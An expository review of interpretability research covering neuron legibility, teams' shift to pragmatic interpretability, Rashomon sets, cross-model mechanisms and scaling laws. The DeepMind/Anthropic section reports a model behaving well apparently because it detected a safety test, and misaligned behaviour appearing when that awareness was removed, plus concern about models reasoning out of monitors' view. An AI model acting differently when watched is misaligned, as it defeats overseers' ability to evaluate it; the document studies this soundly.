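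He gives rougher numbers for language models. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows related offshoots during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

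The *Media Monitor* summary includes several replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of top models' inner workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it did little to change the big picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

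The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, so Potts had a point in October. More evidence appeared in November, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that these descriptions help predict when they fire. They also showed an exception, a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

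The paper's five authors, including Cammarata, are all from Goodfire, which has a stake in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Results from outside the company are therefore especially useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked with Anthropic, also conclude in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier research had assumed. They tested neurons in open models, choosing them by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered the models about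 as well as trained methods did. These tests support the claim that many neurons have a usable meaning, but a neuron can be a good detector without anyone knowing how the rest of the model uses it.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata's 90%, Hilton's 0.01% and an older figure of 1.7% all have different units, so they are not rival estimates of the same quantity. The 1.7% comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, and he cites the figure to show how far the field has come.

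| Figure | Unit | Standard for "understood" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | neurons in GPT-2 | a short description by GPT-4 captures over half the variance in activation |
| about 90% (2026) | neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | the pole has one main job |
| under 0.01% (2026) | inner workings of top models | no agreed standard |

The 1.7% is 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. A neuron can fail that test and still have one main job, if its activation varies a lot for reasons that a short description leaves out. Counting poles separately also raises the share, because a neuron that is positive for one topic and negative for another has two jobs, but only one per pole. The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects a different standard as well as better tools and newer models. Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide and notes that it depends on how many weak activations one counts.

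Hilton's figure is harder to interpret, because "inner workings" don't come in countable units. It probably means that researchers can follow almost none of what a top model does from start to finish. That could be true even if most neurons can be understood individually. Similarly, every question in the lender's long tree is in plain language, yet the officer read its branches for a week without seeing the rule.

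The two numbers could even describe the same model. Suppose that nine in ten neurons are legible, scattered at random, and that we count a mechanism as understood only if all its neurons are legible. A mechanism of 88 neurons then has a chance of 0.9⁸⁸, or just under 0.01%, of being understood. Neither Cammarata nor Hilton made this calculation, and a mechanism with one puzzling neuron may still be mostly clear, but it shows how much the result depends on whether we count neurons or mechanisms.

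Real outputs involve far more than 88 neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes how Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons a model needs by switching off the weakest ones for each token, a word or piece of a word. They kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that the model had selected for the token, and left a part that is always active untouched. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. In a model with forty layers, that would still leave 12,800 neurons at work on one token, which would take a person over 200 hours to examine at one minute each.

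The test covered one model, so inneratom-ai repeated it on 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token as the smallest, which leaves a reader more to examine.

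A small rise in the average loss may also hide large errors on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers wanted to look inside models partly to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters also points out that outsiders do not know whether Goodfire's methods work on the leading companies' models, whose architectures are secret.

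### Why two leading teams changed their aims

Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from complete reverse-engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on tasks with a clear result, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

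The team gives practical and scientific reasons. Models now behave in ways worth studying directly, such as acting differently when they detect a test, and the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It was also disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious research. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and expected classifiers built from their features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were useful for discovering unexpected things inside models.

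Nanda and colleagues take their main example of the new approach from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this awareness. When they subtracted that direction from the activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method. Nanda and colleagues stress that the researchers understood the model very incompletely and did not need to understand it better. The example is a good argument for their choice of projects, but it also shows that people can control a behaviour without understanding the logic behind it.

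Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. One example of the newer work is the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to find which concepts a model is representing partway through its computation.

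Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, for example in attacks on real people and computer systems. It also worries that a model's written reasoning will reveal less in future, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore wants ways to monitor activations directly.

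Some researchers saw DeepMind's announcement as a surrender. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have planned the practical effects of their discoveries. Another, a long-standing sceptic, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that the field keeps finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is actually happening.

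Anthropic's decision is little evidence of whether full transparency is possible. A company that has to investigate incidents this month could make the same decision for the same reasons even if it were sure that complete understanding was ten years away. At most, the decision suggests that the team did not expect to finish soon.

DeepMind's account is better evidence because it reports what happened when a capable team tried. It counts against sparse autoencoders as a route to full understanding and makes quick success seem less likely. But Nanda and colleagues say they cannot rule out success with more time and investment. Their account is good evidence of what Müller calls standard opacity, where the experts do not know how a system works, but not of deep opacity, where they cannot know.

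Their list of obstacles also begins with superposition, which Cammarata now disputes. If he is right, superposition is a smaller obstacle than they thought, but self-repair remains, as does the difficulty of following a model through long conversations and tool use, where what it does at one step changes the input to the next.

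## Do models of one family share one decision logic?

Suppose the loan officer did work out the complete logic of the lender's network. Next month the lender retrains it on newer files, and a rival trains a network with the same architecture on its own files. How much of her work applies to the two new networks? The function class of a large neural network, unlike the "at least *k* criteria" class, guarantees almost nothing about how its models treat applicants, so researchers have to compare trained models to see what they have in common.

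### What does one model represent?

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, uses an old distinction from psychology between *idiographic* research, which describes an individual case, and *nomothetic* research, which looks for general truths about a population. Trott thinks research on the insides of language models mostly aims to be nomothetic, although each study examines only particular models. Olah's team gave a practical reason for this aim. If the same features and circuits turn up in every network, researchers can catalogue them once, like the chemical elements. Otherwise, they can only study a few important models and hope these stop changing every year. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, add that recurring circuits might let researchers apply findings from small models to the largest ones.

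A sample supports a general claim only if we can say which population it represents. Trott defines a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, and points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of such models would look like. Existing models are a poor substitute because companies and universities built them for their own purposes.

We can still sample a narrower population, the models that one learning procedure could produce from one dataset. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so retraining with new seeds gives a random sample. If ten out of ten retrained networks treat a recent move as a warning sign, the lender can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the networks from this procedure would do so. If the true share were lower, ten out of ten would happen less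 than 5% of the time. To raise the 74% to 95%, the lender would need 59 networks without an exception. This result doesn't apply to the rival's network, which has different training data.

### Equally accurate models can use different features

Many different models may predict about equally well from the same data. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a function class *F* whose expected loss is at most a small margin ε above that of a reference model:

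*R*(ε) = { *f* in *F* : loss(*f*) ≤ loss(reference) + ε }

A model's reliance on a feature is its loss after scrambling that feature divided by its loss before. Scrambling gives each applicant the value of another, randomly chosen applicant. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling doesn't change the loss, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the loss. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among models in the Rashomon set.

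Suppose a lender has two records of whether an applicant has low debt, one from the application form and one from a credit bureau. Each shows low debt for half of the applicants, and the two agree for 98% of them. If the lender uses either record alone, it wrongly predicts repayment for 10% of applicants, with equal numbers of wrong approvals and wrong refusals. When the records conflict, half of the applicants repay, whichever record shows low debt. Two yes-or-no features allow 16 possible decision rules. Four are wrong 10% of the time and the other twelve at least 50% of the time, so those four make up the Rashomon set for any sensible margin.

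| Approve if low debt appears | Errors | Reliance on form | Reliance on bureau | Reliance on both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the form | 10% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| in the bureau's record | 10% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| in both | 10% | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| in either | 10% | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Scrambling the form makes the form rule no better than random guessing, so its errors rise from 10% to 50% and its reliance on the form is 5. The rule that requires low debt in both records still uses the bureau's intact record, so its errors rise only to 30%.

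The form's model class reliance therefore runs from 1 to 5, and so does the bureau's. An engineer who studied only the form rule would conclude that the form is essential and the bureau irrelevant, which is false of the other three rules. But if she scrambles both records together, the reliance is 5 for every rule. All the accurate models rely on debt and differ only in where they get that information.

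*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) explains that a feature matters to every good model if the lower end of this range is high, and to none if the upper end is low. For small decision trees, the paper's method can list the whole Rashomon set, which gives the range directly. Fisher and colleagues left open how to calculate the range for neural networks.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that scrambling can also mislead when features depend on each other. Scrambling the form makes the two records conflict for half of the applicants instead of 2%, so the 3s in the table mostly reflect cases that rarely occur. Scrambling also measures only how much worse one trained model does without the form. To measure the effect on the learning procedure, the lender would have to delete the form from its data and retrain. Its errors would then stay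 at 10%, because the new model would use the bureau's record instead.

The range can also help explain a model that outsiders can't inspect. Fisher and colleagues studied a flexible class of models that predict the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program for estimating the risk of reoffending, and concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in its scores. This conclusion depends on their assumption that the class contains at least one accurate model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

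### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

The four debt rules agree on 98% of applicants, but their accuracy on the old data doesn't show how well each would work if the data changed. Suppose the bureau's database fails and lists everybody as having low debt. The form rule and the rule that requires both records are still wrong 10% of the time, but the other two approve everybody and are wrong half of the time.

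D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a learning procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data like the training data. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic in which β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is the number of days an infection lasts. Early case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so we cannot work out the two values separately from them. Both β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 give growth of 0.2 per day, but in a population without immunity, about 30% of people would be ill at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

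D'Amour and colleagues tested whether real systems have the same problem by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |

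The copies' accuracy varied over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict which copies would do best on pixelated ones. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images, which matters more for individual decisions than their nearly identical accuracy on those images.

The same study includes a real case of near-duplicate features. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can stand in for another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of eye pressure from different choices among such variants. The models performed about equally well on British people, who dominated the training data, but their performance varied much more on other people, and performance on the two groups was only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.135). In another test, 100 versions of the language model BERT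 scored how similar two sentences were, all with about the same accuracy. The correlation between each version's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Later work finds the same pattern. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), initial weights and data order did not affect accuracy on familiar data, but they often changed accuracy on unfamiliar data by 10% or more, and by over 90% in the most extreme case. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) identifies the initial weights as the main source of disagreement between models of similar accuracy. Its measure of ambiguity, which reflects how many cases get conflicting predictions, reached about 50%.

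Developers can reduce the disagreement between models, so they partly control how much the members of a family share. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) correct unusual labels that no good model can predict, repair biases in small regions of the data and reconcile pairs of conflicting models, while keeping accuracy competitive.

### The effect in one model and the average effect

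When retrained models differ, "the effect of the form" has two meanings. It can be the effect in one trained model, or the average over all the models that the learning procedure might produce. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) defines the average as an expected value and estimates it from *k* models trained on different data:

average effect ≈ (1/*k*) × [ effect in model 1 + … + effect in model *k* ]

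To measure the effect with partial dependence, we change the form from high debt to low debt for every applicant. The approval rate rises by 100 percentage points under the form rule, by 0 under the bureau rule and by 50 under each of the other two. If training produces the four rules equally often, the average effect is 50 points. It would also be 50 if training produced only the form rule and the bureau rule, equally often, but then no model would have the average effect. Anyone who reports the average should therefore report the spread too.

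A refused applicant needs to know the effect in the model used to refuse her. If that model uses the bureau's record, correcting the form won't help her, whatever the average effect across models is. An engineer who retrains every month needs the average and the spread. The answer can still be unstable when it is based on every good model instead of one. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that earlier measures of importance for a Rashomon set were unstable, and proposes a replacement.

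### When do two models have the same mechanism?

Models that differ in their outputs might still have many working parts in common. To tell whether they do, we need to know what counts as the same part in two networks. The position of an attention head within its layer is arbitrary, for example, so the third head in one network need not correspond to the third head in another. Trott proposes five ways parts can correspond, borrowing from how neuroscientists classify cells.

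| Axis of correspondence | The parts in the two models |
|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job |
| Developmental | form at a similar point in training |
| Positional | sit in the same layer or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | connect with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | correspond to similar geometric structures among the weights or activations |

Trott regards only the functional axis as strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. The others describe how far the similarity goes.

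He tested two of the axes on a very simple part, an attention head that looks mainly at the token just before the current one. If *A*(*i*, *j*) is the share of its attention that a head gives to token *j* when it is at token *i*, its score for a passage of *n* tokens is

score = [ *A*(2, 1) + *A*(3, 2) + … + *A*(*n*, *n* − 1) ] / (*n* − 1)

Trott calculated this score for every head in Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data. He used four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine seeds per size and 16 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) per seed. He ran each of the 576 checkpoints on sentences from ten English stories.

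Strong heads of this kind appeared at about the same point in every model, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens out of about 300 billion. A single curve for all the models accounted for 95% of the variation. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached higher scores. The growth curves of two models had an average correlation of 0.99 if the models were the same size and 0.95 if they were different sizes. The similar starting point is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate strongly.

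The positions of the heads were much less regular. In the smallest models, the strongest heads were in the third layer for some seeds and the fourth for others, and positions varied even more between model sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports the same pattern for the ability to work out which meaning of an ambiguous word fits the context. Seeds of the smallest Pythia model acquired this ability on the same schedule, but the heads that mattered most were in different layers.

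Trott presents his test as an easy case, since it covers one simple kind of head in closely related models. He measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so the functional axis remains untested. Broader comparisons suggest that the regularity extends beyond these heads. *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same large-scale structure in four seeds of a small model, with unexplained differences in the details.

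### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known candidate for a mechanism that many models share. Suppose a text contains "Dana Moreau" and later "Dana" again. An earlier attention head has stored, at the position of "Moreau", the information that the previous word was "Dana". At the second "Dana", the induction head uses this information to locate "Moreau" and make it more likely as the next word. This works for any repeated sequence, including names that were not in the model's training data.

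According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), induction heads form very early in training in models of any size, as long as the model has several heads and at least two layers. The second layer is necessary because an induction head relies on information about the preceding token that an earlier layer has to supply. Researchers tested this by changing the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). This is better evidence than switching off a head in a finished model, which shows only that the model depends on the head after training.

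The timing varies more between families than within one. In the original study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), induction heads formed after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared three models with about a billion weights each and could identify the circuit by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 20 billion in OLMoE and 23 billion in OLMo. In all three, it soon grew to three to six heads and then barely changed. But the models differed in whether heads that attend to the previous token or heads that attend to the current one became common first.

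Trott suggests that induction heads are so widespread because they work directly on tokens, and looking up what followed a token last time is an obvious way to predict the next one. The training goal therefore favours them in almost any language model, much as every accurate rule for the lender's data had to use debt. Researchers still disagree about how much induction heads contribute to a model's general ability to learn from its input.

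### Comparing mechanisms without a full interpretation

Two models can do the same job with different mechanisms. For example, a good language model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use one circuit to do this, while the Pythia models share a different one.

Such studies take a lot of work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models use the same mechanism without describing it. In each of *n* rounds, they make a variant of each model by changing parts that play no role in the task, so the variant keeps the original's mechanism. They then count how often a model's activations are at least as similar to its own variant's as to the other model's. If this happens *s* times in the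 2*n* comparisons, the score, which they call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − | *s*/*n* − 1 |

If the two models share a mechanism, each should resemble the other about as much as its own variants. Each model will then be closer to its own variant about half the time, so *s* is about *n* and the score is close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0.

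Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks they had designed, so they knew the mechanisms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted to find duplicates, with 100 different networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

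On the task with John and Mary, the average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between GPT-2 and Pythia was 0.13. This agrees with the earlier studies and suggests that a researcher could study this behaviour in a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion. The method still requires somebody to find out first which parts play no role in the task. A few pairs from different families also scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

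Comparing which components two models use is a less reliable way to tell whether they share a decision logic. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for unrelated tasks, such as addition and answering science questions, overlap in their larger components but not in their individual neurons. Two models, or two tasks, can therefore involve the same components but different algorithms.

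Even one model may not have a single mechanism for what people consider a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants and found that a circuit for one variant often fails to explain the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), however, found that different circuits for the same task had a common core in five models. The core alone gave the correct answer 72–107% as much probability as the full circuit did. A claim that two models share a mechanism should therefore specify the inputs as well as the task.

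### Do large models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Plato compared what we perceive to shadows on the wall of a cave, and the paper treats images and text as two sets of shadows of the same world. They expect larger models to be more alike because few representations suit many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

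Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others whose activations were most similar in a vision model. They did the same for the captions in a language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks were more alike than the rest. But the match between language and vision reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, and they left open whether that is a lot.

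Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later questioned these measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They show that bigger networks can score higher even when they have nothing in common, because wide networks have more chance similarities and deep ones have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they compared each score with scores for randomly shuffled pictures and captions. After the correction, the correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole arrangement of inputs, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

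Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that the nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures are often not very near. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the match fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a picture of a car, a vision model might now find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions that name the same make. The match stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours along with the collection. They therefore think that vision and language models share broad categories but not the finer structure within them.

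In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the studies conflict partly because their tests differ in strictness. An item's ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million must be far more similar to it than its ten nearest out of 1,024, so at least part of the drop comes from the stricter test. They also found that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend because of how it treats the best match between layers. They consider it still an open question whether whole arrangements converge.

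Some similarity between models may come from their shared architecture rather than from learning about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). The trained models were most similar in how they represented the input and differed in how they reasoned from it.

Even complete convergence of representations would not show how a model uses them to make decisions. Rules A and B, for example, represent every applicant by the same three answers but give different decisions for most kinds of applicant.

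Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, avoid this problem by comparing the models' next-token predictions. Models that differ only in their seed quickly become more alike early in training, then diverge sharply and slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, and the smallest never do. The models also agree more on common words and grammatical words than on rare words and content words. A family of large models may therefore be more uniform than a family of small ones, at least on ordinary text.

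### Which findings carry over?

*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models for programming code, criticises the habit of treating universality as one yes-or-no question. The comparisons above support this criticism, because some kinds of findings carry over between models more than others.

| Finding about one model | Where it also tends to hold | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar kinds of cases | other seeds | accuracy on unfamiliar cases |
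| Reliance on information that accurate predictions require | every accurate model in the function class | which of several duplicate features supplies it |
| A simple mechanism that the training goal favours | other seeds, sizes and families | its layer, and its timing in other families |
| The mechanism for a narrow task | other sizes in the same family, in the case tested | the mechanism in other families |
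| Broad categories of inputs | even models trained on different kinds of data | finer distinctions, and how the model reasons |

Better tools might make such generalisations less necessary. If software could automatically find the circuits in every new model, researchers could run it again after each retraining. Trott replies that they would still need a theory of which differences between models matter, if only to make sense of the results. Until such software exists, a theory would also save them from starting again with every model.

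The loan officer can expect next month's network to be about as accurate on ordinary applicants, provided the new files resemble the old ones, and to rely on debt in some form. She has to check again which record of debt it uses and how it treats unusual applicants. If she found a circuit in the old network, she can look for one with the same function in the new one, but she should not expect it to be in the same place. Individual decisions transfer least, since an equally accurate network trained from another seed might have approved an applicant whom this one refused.

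## Can there be general laws for a whole class of learning systems?

By comparing trained networks, the loan officer can learn what several of them have in common. With a general law, she would know something about next month's network before anyone trains it. Statisticians have had such laws for decades, and people can use them without knowing how any rule in the class produces its decisions.

### A guarantee for every rule at once

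Three yes-or-no criteria allow 256 approval rules. Suppose the lender has files on 10,000 past cases, drawn independently from the population it will serve. A rule's observed error is the share of these cases it gets wrong, and its true error is the share it would get wrong in the population. If we fix one rule before looking at *n* cases, the chance that its two errors differ by more than *t* is at most 2*e*^(−2*nt*²) (Hoeffding's inequality).

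But the lender chooses its rule after looking at the files, so it may choose one that did well by luck. To allow for this, we add up the chances for all the rules in the function class *F*. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than *t* is then at most 2|*F*|*e*^(−2*nt*²). If we set this equal to a small number δ and solve for *t*, we find that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in *F* satisfies

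gap between observed and true error ≤ √[ ln(2|*F*| / δ) / (2*n*) ]

For 256 rules, 10,000 cases and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the limit is √(9.23 / 20,000), or about 2.1 percentage points. For a single rule fixed in advance, it is 1.4 points. Covering the other 255 rules adds so little because the limit depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm.

If the lender's rule got 10% of the past cases wrong, the officer can be confident that its true error is between about 7.9% and 12.1%. This bound applies whichever rule the lender uses, so she cannot tell from it whether the lender would refuse Dana. A rule could also wrongly refuse everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants, which would add only one percentage point to its total error. The guarantee holds only if the past cases represent the future ones. Loan files often don't, because a lender finds out whether people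 repay only if it lends to them.

The bound is useless for deep networks. If each of the network's ten million weights takes up 32 bits, the class contains up to 2^320,000,000 networks. With 10,000 cases, the formula limits the gap to about 10,500 percentage points, although no gap can exceed 100. The lender would need about 240 billion cases to bring the limit back down to 2.1 points. Real networks often do well on new data after training on far fewer cases than they have weights.

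Statisticians have more refined ways to measure the size of a class, but the main difficulty remains that such a guarantee covers every network in the class, including those that training would never find. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl of the University of Tübingen cite an experiment in which changing how the training labels matched the images changed how well a network handled new images. The function class stayed the same, so it cannot by itself explain why networks succeed.

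Nguyen (2026) says in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the classical bounds still help explain why networks tend to generalise better with more data. Classical reasoning also suggests that larger models should generalise worse than simpler ones, but larger networks often generalise better.

### Scaling laws

Researchers can also measure how well-trained networks typically improve as they grow, and extrapolate. The result is a scaling law. The most common one for language models, named after a model called Chinchilla, is

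*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. *L* is the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and the data became. The other two terms are the loss added by the model and the data being finite. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the five constants to their losses, and then put in the *N* and *D* of a model they have not yet trained to predict its loss.

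*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives a fit with *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 477.82, α = 0.3473, *B* = 2143.62 and β = 0.3672. Suppose we have a model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens of data, and want to know what we would gain by making both ten times as large.

| Part of the loss | 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 10 billion weights, 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.817 | 1.817 |
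| *A*/*N*^α | 0.358 | 0.161 |
| *B*/*D*^β | 0.354 | 0.152 |
| Predicted loss | 2.53 | 2.13 |

The larger model would typically give the right token a probability of *e*^(−2.13), or 12%, up from 8%. Training it would take about a hundred times as much computation, because the amount needed is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. The paper describes the fit as relatively poor and uses a small neural network to predict the loss instead.

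Some forecasts of this kind have been accurate to within 1%. Marin, an open project that trains language models, published a forecast of the final loss before training a model with 25 billion weights. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which took 300 times less computation than the training run. The approach also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small models of particle physics data and used it to predict five models trained with up to 113 times as much computation. The largest error was 0.66%.

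These errors are larger than the percentages suggest, because loss falls so slowly as computation increases. On the fit in the table, lowering the larger model's loss by 1% would take about 50% more computation. Marin still did well by this stricter standard, since an error of 0.2% corresponds to about 8% more computation.

Other forecasts have been worse. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fitted the original data well but predicted larger models less and less accurately as the gap in computation grew. One reason is that the formula adds up the effects of size and data as if they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, let them interact by raising the sum to a power *k*:

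*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k*

On their own training runs, this cut the average error for the largest models from 5.17% to 0.70%. On another group's runs, it made little difference for the largest models (2.46% against 2.31%) but helped with models larger in only one respect. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found that the formula with *k* gave better predictions for models left out of the fit. In both formulas, the loss always falls as the model grows, so neither can represent overfitting, where a larger model does worse on new data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) observed this in small networks that read handwritten digits.

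Even with the right formula, the data may not determine the constants. For example, the curves 2 + *C*^(−0.3) and 1.8 + 1.2*C*^(−0.233), where *C* is the amount of computation, differ by less than 0.4% between *C* = 1 and *C* = 10. But the first falls to 2.09 at *C* ≈ 3,100 and the second at *C* ≈ 440, so someone using them to plan a large run would get budgets that differ by a factor of seven.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that the Rashomon effect also occurs among the laws, not only among the models. For four published series of language models, they looked for fits at least as good as the standard procedure's. At 300 times the largest computation in the series, these fits gave estimates of the computation needed for a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the difference arises because the standard procedure doesn't find the best fit. Better software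 would reduce the difference but not always remove it. In an artificial example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

A scaling law also depends on how the models are trained. The two most influential studies disagreed about how to divide additional computation between more weights and more data. The 2020 study recommended increasing the number of weights much faster than the data, and as a result developers trained several large models on too little data. The 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count weights and how to tune the training settings.

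In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show how much this tuning matters by fitting laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they found no law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The law describes the best performance each size of model can reach, so it is little help in predicting the performance of a network that a lender trains once with default settings.

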